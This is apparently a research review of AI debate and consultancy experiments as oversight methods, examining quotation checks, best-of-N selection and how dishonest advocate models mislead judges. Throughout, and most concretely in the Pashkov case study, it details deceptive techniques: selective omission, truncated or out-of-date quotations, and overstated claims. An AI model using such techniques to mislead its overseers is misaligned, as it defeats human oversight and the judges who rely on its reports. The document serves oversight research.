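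The groups are also not cleanly separated. One of the tasks with a hidden text, BoolQ, asks yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and models often already know the answers. In the tasks without a text, the judge's instructions still include a warning not to trust unverified quotations, although there is nothing to verify. This warning probably had little effect.

The closest comparison is between two versions of GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. In one version, the advocate and the judge see only the question and the answers. In the other, the advocate also has an expert's explanation of the correct answer, which it can quote. Both versions cover the same subjects, but the explanation gives the advocate knowledge as well as something to quote. An honest advocate that could not solve the problem can now copy the expert's reasoning. A dishonest one has to support its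 answer from a text explaining why a different answer is right, which is much harder than finding a suggestive passage in a long story. Higher accuracy in this version could therefore come from the better-informed advocate, the one-sided source or the verified quotations.

Kenton and colleagues marked passages in every task that had a text to quote, so they could not isolate what the marks contribute. To do that, they would have had to run the same task with the same text but without the marks.

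### The missing comparison

No later experiment appears to have done this. A suitable design would keep the stories, questions and models the same, allow quotations throughout, and change only who knows about the check:

| Version | Does the advocate expect a check? | Does the judge see the marks? |
|---|---|---|
| No check | No | No |
| Check hidden from the judge | Yes | No |
| Check hidden from the advocate | No | Yes |
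| Ordinary verification | Yes | Yes |

The difference in judges' performance between the first and last versions would be the full effect of verification. The other two versions would show how verification helps. If judges did better whenever the advocate expected a check, even without seeing the marks, the tool would be useful mainly as a deterrent. If they improved only when they saw the marks, its main benefit would be exposing false quotations.

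The relabelling test in the previous section comes closest to this, but the debaters wrote their arguments expecting a check, so the test could not show what they would have invented without one. The judge was also told to distrust unmarked quotations, so a missing mark gave it a reason for doubt that a judge who had never heard of the marks would not have.

The result of the missing comparison would depend heavily on how often the advocate fabricates. Suppose, for illustration, that a dishonest advocate wins 50% of its sessions with real passages and 80% with invented ones. If it invents evidence in one session out of ten when nobody checks, it wins 53% overall, and a check that stops all fabrication lowers its success by three points. If it always invents evidence when nobody checks, the same check lowers its success by 30 points. Judge accuracy changes by half as much, because honest advocates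 make up the other half of the sessions. A test with a fairly truthful model could therefore make verification look almost useless. With 400 questions, a three-point difference in the dishonest advocate's success would be too small to distinguish from chance.

The experimenters would therefore need an advocate with an incentive to fabricate. Best-of-N sampling could provide one if the model that picks the most persuasive argument is shown the same marks as the judge, or none. Without a check, that model would sometimes pick an argument because of an invented quotation. An advocate trained to persuade would be an even harder test.

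Indirect evidence suggests that unchecked reports can mislead a judge who knows nothing about the subject. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), language models read news reports about invented people and decided whether the claims in them were true. The models almost never accepted a claim without a report, but Gemini Flash accepted 93% of the false claims after reading one report. Across the models, true and false claims were accepted at nearly the same rate. These judges had no advocate to question and no warning about fabricated quotations, so they may have been more trusting than a judge in consultancy. Still, they were in a similar position to a judge who has not read the story and cannot tell real passages from invented ones.

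Marks could also make some verdicts worse. A dishonest advocate with a real but misleading passage may gain credibility when the program labels it "verified". *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews experiments in which models gave too much weight to signals of this kind. For example, judges who saw earlier scores moved towards them, even when instructed to ignore them. However, judges who received a wrong reference answer often ignored it. Reporting only average accuracy could hide worse verdicts in cases with dishonest advocates. If honest and dishonest advocates were equally common, and marks helped the honest ones win ten points more often and the dishonest ones five points more often, accuracy would rise by 2.5 points even though the judge had become easier to deceive.

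## What changes when the advocate becomes more persuasive

The model judge's 54% accuracy in consultancy came from sessions with an unusually persuasive advocate. Khan and colleagues used best-of-16 sampling, so the judge read only the most convincing of 16 arguments in each round. The judge did better with less selection, although the program checked the quotations the same way each time.

### Best-of-N with the marks visible

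In each round of a consultancy, best-of-N sampling goes through these steps:

1. The advocate model writes more drafts than it needs. For best-of-16 it writes 48, so that enough of them fall between 140 and 300 words.
2. Software removes the advocate's private reasoning and keeps only the text that the judge would see.
3. The quotation program marks every tagged quotation as verified or unverified.
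4. A second model, which has not read the story, reads the conversation so far with one draft added. It answers with a single letter, A or B, for whichever answer it now thinks is right.
5. The software records the logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the advocate's letter.
6. The draft with the highest value enters the transcript. The judge never sees the others.

Khan and colleagues call the second model the *preference model*. They mostly used GPT-4-Turbo for it, which was also their main judge, so the advocate in effect tested every argument on a copy of the judge. The procedure doesn't require knowing the right answer, and it works the same way for honest and dishonest advocates.

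The selection can depend on small differences in how persuasive the drafts are. Khan and colleagues print two drafts from the debate about whether Corrigan sees Gorb as a hero. The preference model gave the debater's answer a probability of 99.98% after the draft that quotes Corrigan's curt farewell and 95.4% after a draft with other quotations, so either draft would probably have won the round.

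Because the program marks the quotations before the preference model reads them, drafts with invented passages should tend to lose. If the program checked only the winning draft, they would often win. But the preference model has no similar way to detect that a draft leaves out an inconvenient passage. Checking first therefore probably shifts the pressure from fabrication to selective quotation, so that the surviving drafts are the ones whose real passages best support the assigned answer, whether or not it is right.

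Khan and colleagues did not test this inference in consultancy, though some of their other findings fit it. In debate, stronger debaters used more verified quotations, chose longer ones and repeated themselves less. The critic model, which advises the advocate in some versions, is explicitly instructed to encourage selective quotation. If a passage "accidentally supports the opposing side", the critic should tell the advocate to replace it.

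There are two reasons for caution. First, the preference model may give the marks less weight than the judge does. It has to answer with one letter and cannot write out its reasoning, whereas the judge began to take the marks into account only after Khan and colleagues had changed both its instructions and its reasoning step. They report the relabelling test for the judge but not for the preference model. Second, the preference model rates the whole argument, including the sentences around the quotations, so a draft can win by describing a passage more cleverly rather than choosing a better one.

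### Dishonest advocates gain more than honest ones

As N increased, dishonest advocates became more persuasive relative to honest ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues then compared a larger set of advocates, including some that had rewritten their arguments with help from a critic. The judge was less accurate with the advocates that won more of their sessions overall.

Judge accuracy depends on how much more persuasive the honest side is than the dishonest side, so it falls only when the dishonest side's persuasiveness increases more. The decline that Khan and colleagues observed therefore understates how much easier the judge became to deceive.

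Part of the relationship between winning and accuracy is arithmetic. An advocate who wins 90% of its sessions, half of them honest and half dishonest, must win at least 80% of the dishonest ones, because it cannot win more than 100% of the honest ones. The judge's accuracy can then be no higher than 60%. If the advocate always wins, the judge's accuracy is exactly 50%, and Khan and colleagues add this point to their data before fitting a line. The slope of that line is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The decline in accuracy as N increases is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on the added point.

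The same kind of selection had the opposite effect in debate, where judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. In debate one side's gain is the other's loss, and here the honest side benefited. A lone advocate, by contrast, can become more convincing on both sides of a question. Recchia and colleagues summarise the consultancy result by saying that judges agree more often with stronger advocates, so their accuracy drops.

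Some evidence suggests that people react similarly. In a separate trial with 519 judgements, Khan and colleagues gave their human judges two weaker advocates, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both were much less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo, and the judges' accuracy differed less between honest and dishonest advocates. However, the batches contained different questions.

This trial also showed that model judges' ratings of advocates are an imperfect guide to how people respond to them. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo had very similar results with human judges, although model judges had rated Claude 2.1 far higher, by a wider margin than separated it from GPT-4-Turbo. An advocate selected by GPT-4-Turbo's ratings is therefore not necessarily the one that would deceive people most often, and selection by human ratings might produce a more dangerous one.

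### Why the wrong answer had more room to improve

Khan and colleagues suggest that the cause is the models' training. After RLHF, a model tends to argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones. Best-of-N sampling may then help the dishonest advocate more, because it lets the model try deceptive approaches it would not usually take.

Selection probably discards concessions. These models sometimes conceded despite an explicit instruction not to, and rewording a small part of the consultancy instructions produced concessions on an extra 3% of the questions. A draft that concedes will get a very low score from the preference model, so it will be selected only if most of the other drafts concede too. Khan and colleagues also found that, in debate, the preference model's ratings varied more among a dishonest debater's drafts than among an honest one's, which leaves more to gain from picking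 the best of the dishonest debater's drafts.

But the dishonest side could gain more even without any special weakness from RLHF. Suppose that each draft has a fixed chance p of convincing the judge, that the drafts are independent, and that the preference model always finds a convincing draft if there is one. The advocate's chance of winning is then

1 − (1 − p)^N

With invented values of p = 0.9 for honest advocates and p = 0.2 for dishonest ones, the results are:

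| Drafts to choose from | Honest advocate wins | Dishonest advocate wins | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 85% |
| 4 | Almost 100% | 59% | 70% |
| 16 | Almost 100% | 97% | 51% |

The honest advocate gains almost nothing after the first few drafts, while the dishonest one keeps improving. In practice, the drafts come from the same model and resemble one another, so extra drafts help less than in this example. For GPT-4-Turbo debaters, the benefit stopped growing beyond 16 drafts, although Khan and colleagues suspect this was partly because the sampling settings changed for the largest number of drafts.

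These explanations are compatible, and the experiments do not separate them. Separating them would have required an advocate without the usual training in honesty. Khan and colleagues expected such models to argue better for wrong answers but did not test one, and they say it is unclear how even debate would work with deceptive models.

If their explanation is right, verification helped less than the higher accuracy without selection suggests, because part of that accuracy came from the advocate's reluctance to deceive and not from the judge's ability to use checked quotations. An advocate more willing to deceive would start from a lower accuracy, even if further selection then reduced it by less.

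### Human debaters against GPT-4

Michael and colleagues compared advocates of different skill more directly, by having people and GPT-4 argue to human judges. Their software verified the quotations from both.

| | Human advocates | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancies | 96 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy overall | 74% | 80% |
| Judge accuracy with dishonest advocates | 60% | 87% |
| New quotation per round, out of 500 characters | 402 | 169 |
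| Share of quoted material that repeats earlier quotations | 2% | 26% |
| Average number of rounds | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Dishonest human advocates deceived the judges in 40% of cases, while dishonest GPT-4 advocates did so in 13%. GPT-4 was also less convincing when it was honest. Judges were right in 74% of those sessions, compared with about 88% for honest human advocates. The 88% is inferred from the overall accuracy and assumes that the assignments split evenly. Skilled humans therefore outperformed GPT-4 by about 14 points when honest and 27 points when dishonest, roughly the same pattern as in best-of-N sampling.

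Surprisingly, judges did better when GPT-4 was defending the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who catches the model in a clumsy lie, or gets it to produce a good argument for the other side, can be fairly sure which answer is wrong. When the model is defending the right answer, the judge has no such evidence and may keep doubting it if it argues poorly.

The human advocates had reasons to become more persuasive. A leaderboard ranked them by the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to their answer. After each session, they learned the judge's verdict and filled in a survey about the session. GPT-4 had only its instructions, which Michael and colleagues did not work hard to optimise. They accept that GPT-4's weakness as a dishonest advocate may come from its training to be helpful and honest, as Khan and colleagues suggested for their own models.

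The quotation figures suggest that an advocate can deceive without avoiding evidence. GPT-4 revealed only about 2.6% of the story in an average session, and judges said it was hard to get new quotations out of it. Human advocates showed judges more than twice as much verified text, yet dishonest humans deceived them three times as often as dishonest GPT-4 did. Michael and colleagues think that lone advocates quote heavily because judges do not trust their unsupported claims. However, the published averages combine honest and dishonest sessions, so they do not show whether people quoted as much when defending a wrong answer.

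The extra text also didn't leave judges better informed on average. Michael and colleagues measured how much closer each round brought the judge to certainty about the right answer, and found a gain of about 0.01 bits per round with either kind of advocate. (Going from 50% to complete certainty would be one bit.) The average is so low partly because confident mistakes count heavily in this measure. A judge who moves from 50% to 95% on the right answer gains about 0.9 bits, while one who moves from 50% to 5% loses about 3.3. The experiment's scoring rule also included a penalty for each extra round, and under that rule the average judge would have scored higher by tossing a coin at the start.

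This comparison was not a controlled experiment on persuasiveness. The researchers added GPT-4 partway through the data collection, and the group of participants changed over the months. People also differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides skill at deception. However, the result agrees with the best-of-N results, which a different research team obtained with different advocates and a model judge.

### Advocates trained to win

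Best-of-N sampling picks from arguments the model can already write. Training changes the model itself, and it is also how a developer would use a judge's approval as a reward.

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of Claude 2 by reinforcement learning to argue about QuALITY stories. For each question, the model wrote one argument for each answer, and a judge model that had not read the story compared them. Let z_own be the judge's raw score for the answer that an argument defends, and z_other its score for the other answer. The reward for the argument was

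reward = z_own − z_other

The reward therefore kept growing as the judge became surer, so a narrow win earned less than an overwhelming one.

In Radhakrishnan's experiments, the judge saw the same verification tags that Khan and colleagues later adopted. Radhakrishnan did not limit how much a debater could quote. He planned to penalise the model if it began to copy out large parts of the story, but did not need to, because the amount of quotation stayed roughly constant during training. The debaters still became more persuasive, and best-of-N sampling made the trained ones even more so. After reading about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, he thought the model was learning to find the best evidence for its side. If the check had led the model to persuade by choosing better quotations instead of inventing them, one would expect the quotations to improve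 while their amount stayed constant. But he read only a small sample, informally, and did not measure how misleading the chosen passages were.

Each debater in this experiment argued much like a lone advocate, since neither saw what the other had written. Unlike in consultancy, though, the judge read a case for each answer. Its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% when Radhakrishnan trained it as well, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. These figures average over all the debaters, so the improvement reflects the judge's training and not the debaters' skill. When he compared weaker and stronger debaters directly, he found no strong effect on accuracy in either direction.

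Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that judges became more accurate as the debaters learned to win. They trained the debaters by adapting Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of outputs so that it produces the preferred kind more often, to debates with several turns. As in Michael and colleagues' design, the judge saw the story only through certified quotations. They also compared debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer. According to Recchia and colleagues, this was the strongest alternative to debate that Arnesen and colleagues tried. Hearing a case for the other answer, even without a debate, may therefore provide much of what a judge lacks with a single advocate.

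*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, addresses the worry that rewarding debaters for the judge's confidence will teach them to make things up. The speaker answers that debaters can present evidence and are expected to back their factual claims with it. Depending on the task, this could be a link to a scientific paper or a piece of code that the judge can run. The argument also applies to fabrication by a lone advocate, but not to selective use of evidence, because a lone advocate has no opponent to bring up what it left out.

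### How persuasive models have become

GPT-4's record as a poor liar is now weak evidence of what an advocate could do. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that most published experiments on debate between language models used old, weak models. Studies of persuasion have tested much newer systems, but not in consultancy.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They had chosen the proposals themselves, been paid to prepare for about eight hours,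 and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted participants' ratings by 8.3 points compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

In another of their experiments, people donated real money to Save the Children. The AI system raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers.

The AI's advantage in the policy discussions seems to have come from the amount of text it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than debaters who had spent two sessions practising against it. Coaching also led these debaters to make 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but they did not become significantly more persuasive, so a moderate increase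 in facts is not enough by itself.

This study used fact-checking to analyse the conversations. Participants did not receive a list marking which quotations were real and which were invented, and there was no agreed source that a program could have checked them against. The proposals were also matters of opinion, so the AI did not have to defend an answer that its source contradicted. The results therefore do not show how often a current model would deceive a judge who sees only verified quotations, or whether honest and dishonest advocates have improved equally.

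These results make it hard to assume a current advocate would argue as weakly as GPT-4 did. An AI system that matches coached elite debaters when its arguments are kept to human length is more like the human advocates in Michael and colleagues' experiment. The 13% figure for GPT-4 would then be too optimistic, unless honesty training still makes models reluctant to argue for a wrong answer. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also somewhat larger with participants who knew less about the issue, and a judge who has not read the source usually knows nothing about it.

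The length limits in the consultancy experiments may also have protected the judges. Khan and colleagues allowed the advocate 900 words in total, while the unrestricted AI systems in the policy discussions wrote about twice as much in a typical conversation. A longer exchange gives a judge more chances to ask questions, but it also lets the advocate quote many more real passages that suggest the wrong answer.

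## How true quotations mislead

An advocate who can use only real passages still chooses which ones to show, where each one starts and stops, and what to claim about it. *Selective quotation* means quoting accurately while leaving out passages that would change the judge's answer. Published transcripts contain several forms of it, and it seems to have caused most of the wrong verdicts that researchers have examined in consultancy.

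### The forms it takes

The simplest way to mislead with true quotations is omission. The advocate quotes the passages that seem to favour its answer and never mentions the one that rules it out. Each quotation may be complete and fairly described, so the judge cannot find the fault by examining the quotations.

An advocate can also quote the right passage but stop too soon, as with the fragment "Mara trusted the captain" in the earlier example, or cut words from the middle. Michael and colleagues print a debate about a story called "The Avenger" in which the debater for the wrong answer assembled a speech by a character named Robert from five highlighted fragments. The fragments' positions in the story, which the transcript gives, show that the debater skipped about a dozen words and punctuation marks before the last sentence.

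Other quotations are complete but out of date. If a character makes a promise in one scene and breaks it in a later one, an advocate can quote the promise in full and let the judge assume it still holds. In the debate about "The Avenger", the judge got the order of events wrong. The story opens just after Robert has killed a man named Peter, then goes back in time. The right answer was that Robert has feelings about the killing, and the honest debater quoted "A tear was trickling down my cheek" from the opening. The opponent quoted Robert explaining that he is a being of logic. That speech comes later in the text but earlier in the plot, while Peter is still alive. The judge dismissed the honest debater's case as relying on "early information" and chose the wrong answer with 70% confidence after a single round. A panel listing the quotations in the order of the text would not have corrected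 this mistake, and may have encouraged it.

An advocate may also quote a passage in full but overstate what it shows. In another debate, about two doctors' specialties, a debater quoted "we won't have time to culture the stuff" as evidence that one of them was in charge of developing drugs. The opponent pointed out that the quotation says "we". The debater who used the quotation was defending the answer that the dataset marks as correct, so honest advocates can exaggerate too.

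Some of these forms are easier for the judge to detect than others. An attentive judge can compare an exaggerated claim with the quotation meant to support it, and can ask what comes next when a passage stops abruptly. But if the advocate omits relevant evidence entirely, the judge sees no sign that it is missing.

### Why Pashkov sold the arms

Michael and colleagues print four sessions on one question about Fetler's *The Cool War* (1963), a comic spy story. The sessions are a consultancy and a debate between people, and one of each with GPT-4. The researchers call the transcripts "cherry-picked", and they chose this question because human debate led the judge to the right answer and human consultancy did not. The sessions can therefore show how selective quotation works, but they can't establish how often it succeeds.

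In the story, a Soviet spy named Pashkov has orders to go to Stockholm and take the place of Colonel James, an American agent in hospital there. He first visits two Cuban agents who are buying weapons in the city and sells them ammunition. The question is why he does this. The right answer is that he wanted to use them as a scapegoat for his own plans, and the distractor is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

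The story reveals his plan gradually. This table lists the relevant passages in order, with what the judge in the human consultancy saw of each:

| Passage in the story | What the judge saw |
|---|---|
| Pashkov tells the Cubans: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States" | Highlighted, several times |
| He slips one of their invoices into his pocket | Typed once, without highlighting |
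| He orders the goods by telephone and remarks that part of the order will "fall to local authorities by tomorrow" | Nothing |
| He thinks about how to keep the Cubans in town | An altered version, without highlighting |
| He leaves the invoice in a stolen car outside the hospital and takes an ambulance | Nothing |
| He hears that the Cubans are under arrest and that their weapons have come to light | The first part highlighted, a few more words typed |
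| He hears that the Cubans blame "a fat little Russian" for framing them | Nothing |
| He hears about the invoice in the stolen car | Nothing |

The advocate, who was defending the wrong answer, quoted or paraphrased the line about a disturbance close to the United States in five of eleven turns. The line is real, but it is a sales pitch. Pashkov is talking to two strangers, one of them holding a revolver, and he tells them what they would like to hear. The advocate presented the line as a statement of his motive, telling the judge that Pashkov "legit says" he is selling the weapons to trouble the Americans. The advocate also appealed to the alliance between the Soviet Union and Cuba in the missile crisis. That alliance is historical but isn't part of the story, so checking the text could not show whether it explained Pashkov's behaviour.

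Early on, the judge warned the advocate that they were watching for any line it avoided quoting. After the fourth turn, the judge refused any more unhighlighted quotations and asked what a dishonest advocate would quote in favour of the other answer. It is hard to think of better requests from someone who cannot read the story.

The advocate responded by quoting the passage about the Cubans' arrest. The highlighting stopped at the words "a cache", and the advocate explained that they had run out of space for quotations. The next lines would have shown the judge that the Cubans blamed a Russian and that the stolen car contained an invoice. Space was limited, but the advocate had used much of it in the same turn on a conversation about Pashkov's face. According to the position numbers, that conversation takes up 78 words and punctuation marks, compared with 76 for the rest of the arrest passage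 through the invoice.

The advocate then described the arrest as the capture of Pashkov's partners, and said using it to support the other answer would be a "tough sell". The judge saw only one damaging passage, which was incomplete and came with a misleading explanation. The judge's confidence in the wrong answer rose from 50% to 70%.

The advocate had offered to highlight the rest in the next turn, but the judge asked for a plot summary instead. The summary left out the arrest, the stolen car and the invoice. One of its highlighted quotations begins as the flying ambulance reaches the colonel's window. In Fetler's text, only one sentence separates this from the passage where Pashkov leaves the invoice in the car.

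The judge next asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, neither of which mentions the Cubans. When the judge then asked for Pashkov's own thoughts, the advocate quoted the sales pitch again. The story does contain a relevant thought: "Give the Cubans enough to expect more--make sure they stay in town." The advocate had typed a version of this several turns earlier, outside the highlighted text and without the words "to expect more", which made it less obvious that Pashkov was stringing the Cubans along.

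The advocate had typed out the scene of the sale, including the moment when Pashkov pockets the invoice. This gave the judge one useful clue, but the judge never asked what Pashkov did with the invoice. The judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, while suspecting that the advocate was hiding evidence. The transcript does not show whether the advocate left out the passage about the car on purpose or overlooked it.

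### The same question in other sessions

In the human debate, the dishonest debater began with nearly the same words and used the same line about a disturbance. This initially persuaded the judge, who gave the wrong answer a 70% probability after the opening statements, partly because they had not noticed that the honest debater's quotation mentioned weapons.

That quotation came from the arrest report. The honest debater had also quoted the Cubans' complaint about the fat little Russian. When the judge asked how Pashkov had framed them, the honest debater quoted the passage about the invoice in the car and pointed out that the sales conversation came before it. The judge had also asked the dishonest debater for a longer extract around its favourite line, and the highlighted text then included the theft of the invoice. After three rounds, the judge was 99% confident in the right answer.

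This was not a controlled comparison. Participants could judge only one question about each story, so different people presumably judged the two sessions, and they may have differed in skill. But the debate does show that the opponent contributed knowledge of the story. The honest debater knew that the passage about the car existed, whereas the judge in the consultancy had to guess what to ask for.

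In the debate between two copies of GPT-4, both sides quoted the line about a disturbance, each to support its own answer, and both quoted the report of the invoice in the stolen car. The dishonest copy claimed that framing the Cubans added to the trouble near the United States, although the car was in Stockholm. The judge stayed at 50% for three rounds after first seeing the report and ended at 65% for the right answer, barely above the 60% they gave it before the debate. Neither copy quoted the sentence in which Pashkov leaves the invoice in the car, so the judge had no highlighted evidence that he had put it there.

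In the last session, GPT-4 argued alone for the right answer. Its quotations included the sales pitch, Pashkov's thought about keeping the Cubans in town, and several passages about his impersonation of Colonel James, but it never quoted anything about the invoice or the arrest. The judge still ended up 99% confident in the right answer. So the judge didn't need to see the decisive passage to reach a correct verdict, and GPT-4 had left it out even though it would have helped.

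### Counting the errors

Both research teams read the sessions in which human judges chose the wrong answer and labelled the causes. In the trials by Khan and colleagues, judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies. That is roughly 100 sessions, based on the 161 wrong verdicts among 953 judgements and the 12% error rate in debate. In the human consultancies run by Michael and colleagues, judges were wrong in 26% of 96 sessions, or about 25.

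| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts in consultancy | About 25 | About 100 |
| Judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest advocate | 52% | 74% |
| Judge trusted a dishonest advocate without plausible evidence | No such label | 14% |
| Intuition misled the judge | 24% | 3% |
| Judge was inattentive | 20% | 11% |
| Honest advocate used evidence poorly | 20% | 13% |

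Failure to extract key evidence was by far the most common label in both. Khan and colleagues describe dishonest advocates who quoted passages that plausibly supported their answer and avoided those that would have proved it wrong. Judges asked for contrary evidence but often didn't get it. The advocates were following their instructions, which told them to answer the judge's questions "in a way that most supports your argument".

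The contrast between 74% and 14% suggests that these judges were not especially gullible, since most of those who chose the wrong answer had seen some real evidence for it. This is expected if the quotation check works, because an advocate who cannot invent evidence has to find some. But the 74% is a share of the errors made with the check in place, so it is a poor measure of how well the check works. If a better check prevented some of the other errors, the share would rise even though judges made fewer mistakes.

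The counts also narrow the range for how often dishonest advocates won. The label for missing evidence applies only to sessions with a dishonest advocate, so those sessions produced at least 74% of the wrong verdicts, which is about 16% of all consultancies. If half of the consultancies had a dishonest advocate, such advocates won at least 33% of the time, and at most the 44% calculated earlier. In the smaller study, dishonest advocates won 40% of their sessions, or about 19, and the label covers 13 of these, or roughly two-thirds.

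Some judges may be much easier to deceive than others. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy varied far more between judges when the advocate was dishonest than when it was honest. But each judge saw only about 11 dishonest advocates, and luck alone produces more variation when average accuracy is near 60% than when it is near 95%.

### How the researchers assigned the labels

Khan and colleagues based their labels on the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories. Both they and Michael and colleagues could give a verdict several labels, so the percentages for consultancy add up to 138% in the larger study and 168% in the smaller one, an average of 1.4 and 1.7 labels per wrong verdict. A judge may have both missed key evidence and trusted the advocate too readily, so the 74% and 14% for these two causes may overlap, and together they may explain less than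 88% of the errors.

Neither team mentions having a second person label the same sessions independently, which would have shown how much the results depend on the labeller. Some labels require a lot of judgement. In the consultancy about Pashkov, a labeller could blame the advocate for leaving out the car, the judge for ignoring the stolen invoice, or the judge's intuition about Cold War alliances. The teams' figures for intuition, 24% and 3%, may differ partly because the teams understood the label differently.

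The two figures for missing evidence are also hard to compare. In the smaller study, each verdict accounts for four percentage points, and chance could move the 52% by about 20 points in either direction. Its judges could decide when to stop asking questions, unlike those in the larger study. Khan and colleagues' figure also includes consultancies in which a language model asked the questions, so some of the failures to extract evidence were the model's.

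### Would the missing passage have changed the verdict?

The label means that the story contained important evidence the judge never obtained, but the judge might still have answered incorrectly after seeing it. The people who assigned the labels knew the right answer and could consult the story, so a passage that looks decisive to them may not convince someone who sees only an extract.

A dishonest advocate could also have tried to explain the passage away. In the consultancy about Pashkov, the advocate could have admitted that Pashkov framed the Cubans but claimed that he also hoped their weapons would cause trouble for the Americans. The story offers some support for this claim, because when Pashkov orders the ammunition, the man at the embassy tells him that the goods come from an American outlet, so that "Americans get blamed" when the buyers are caught. The judge in the GPT-4 debate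 heard a similar excuse for the report of the invoice and remained undecided for several rounds.

The researchers also labelled only the wrong verdicts. Even when judges were right to reject a dishonest advocate, they may often have lacked the key evidence and decided because the argument seemed weak or evasive. Suppose judges lacked the key passage in 70% of the sessions where a dishonest advocate deceived them and in 70% of those where it did not. Missing evidence would then be common among the errors without distinguishing the judges who were deceived from those who were not. Michael and colleagues mention that careful questioning sometimes brought out the right evidence, but they do not count how often.

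Honest advocates also leave things out. Poor use of evidence by the honest side contributed to 20% of the wrong verdicts in one study and 13% in the other. Judges told the researchers that consultancies were considerably harder to judge than debates, because they could not be sure whether the advocate was lying outright or hiding something relevant.

To measure the effect of the omissions directly, researchers could show new judges consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, adding the missing passage for half the judges and an irrelevant passage of the same length for the other half. The advocate would need a chance to respond to the added passage, as it would in a real session. If the judges who saw the missing passage did much better than the others, the omission probably caused many of the original errors. If they did only slightly better, the advocate's explanations would be the more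 likely cause.

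## True but misleading evidence in newer models and real sources

The error counts for consultancy come from experiments that used science fiction texts and AI models from 2023 and early 2024 as advocates. Newer studies address parts of the problem using real facts and documents, but none of those discussed here combines a single advocate with an independent check of its quotations.

### True statements about the wrong year

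Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, compared true statements that do not apply to a question with false statements that do. Suppose the question is what California's minimum wage was on 1 January 2015. Before answering, a model may see one or two of these statements:

- The correct statement gives the wage on that date.
- The out-of-scope statement gives the wage on 1 January 2016, including the date. It is true, but it answers a different question.
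- The false statement gives the 2016 wage as the wage for 2015.

The out-of-scope and false statements point to the same wrong answer, so researchers can compare how often each kind misleads a model on the same question. The dataset has 959 questions, each with five options, including "Insufficient information". The questions cover minimum wages, facts that vary with time or place, and different people or things with the same name.

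Wang and colleagues tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, all of which anyone can download. For each model, they counted only the questions that it answered correctly without any statement, which was between 388 and 512 of the 959. A wrong answer after reading a statement was therefore likely to reflect the statement's influence. The averages over the six models were:

| Statements the model saw | Share of planted wrong answers |
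|---|---|
| Out-of-scope only | 29.26% |
| False only | 75.38% |
| Out-of-scope and correct | 0.91% |
| False and correct | 21.01% |

The false statement resembles an invented quotation, and the out-of-scope one resembles a real quotation about something else. If a quotation check forced an advocate to replace the false statement with the out-of-scope one, the planted answer would succeed 29% of the time instead of 75%, so about two-fifths of the errors would remain.

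OLMo-2-13B accounts for much of the remainder, because the out-of-scope statement misled it on 73% of questions. Without that model, the average for out-of-scope statements is 20.55%, and slightly more than a quarter of the errors remain.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of truth, because the two statements also differ in whether they apply to the question. Wang and colleagues note that separating these effects would require statements that are both false and out of scope. For a quotation check, though, the combined difference may be more useful, because an advocate who cannot invent evidence often has to settle for passages that are true but less directly relevant.

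Some of the models' initial right answers were probably lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues therefore tested 200 questions with the options in three different orders and kept only those that a model answered correctly in all three. On these, out-of-scope statements misled the models 18% of the time and false ones 58%. Models seem harder to mislead when they know the answer. A judge who has not read the source usually doesn't know it, so true but irrelevant evidence could mislead that judge more often.

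### What an advocate would add

These results are only an analogy for consultancy, because no advocate chose the statements or argued from them. An advocate could leave out the date that reveals the mismatch, or argue that the 2016 wage was already in force in 2015. It could also choose the kind of mismatch that works best. Out-of-scope statements misled the models on 8% of one group of questions about location, but on 74% of questions about people or things that share a name. The groups also differ in content and wording, so the kind of mismatch may not explain the whole difference.

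Other features of the experiment may have made the models easier to mislead than a judge in consultancy. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Nobody warned them that a statement might be misleading, and they could not ask questions. Wang and colleagues did not test larger proprietary models or models that reason before answering. The percentages therefore can't serve as an estimate for consultancy, but they show that a true statement can mislead a model even when nobody misdescribes it.

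The models often failed to notice the mismatch. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues asked them whether each statement applied to the question. The models correctly rejected 62% of the out-of-scope statements, although each gave its date, place or subject explicitly. They chose the planted answer on 66% of the questions after reading a statement they had wrongly accepted, and on 20% after reading one they had correctly rejected. Judging the statement and answering the question were separate requests, so a model may have recognised the mismatch in one and overlooked it in the other.

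Telling the models to be careful reduced planted answers, but it also reduced right ones. Wang and colleagues instructed them to use only statements that applied to the question, not to correct those statements from their own knowledge, and otherwise to choose "Insufficient information". When the models saw only an out-of-scope statement, planted answers fell from 29% to 15%, but right answers fell from 57% to 7%. The drop in right answers followed from the instruction, which barred the models from using their own knowledge. But they also became more hesitant when they had the evidence they needed. With both an out-of-scope and a correct statement, right answers fell from 99% to 94%.

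### What the correct passage changes

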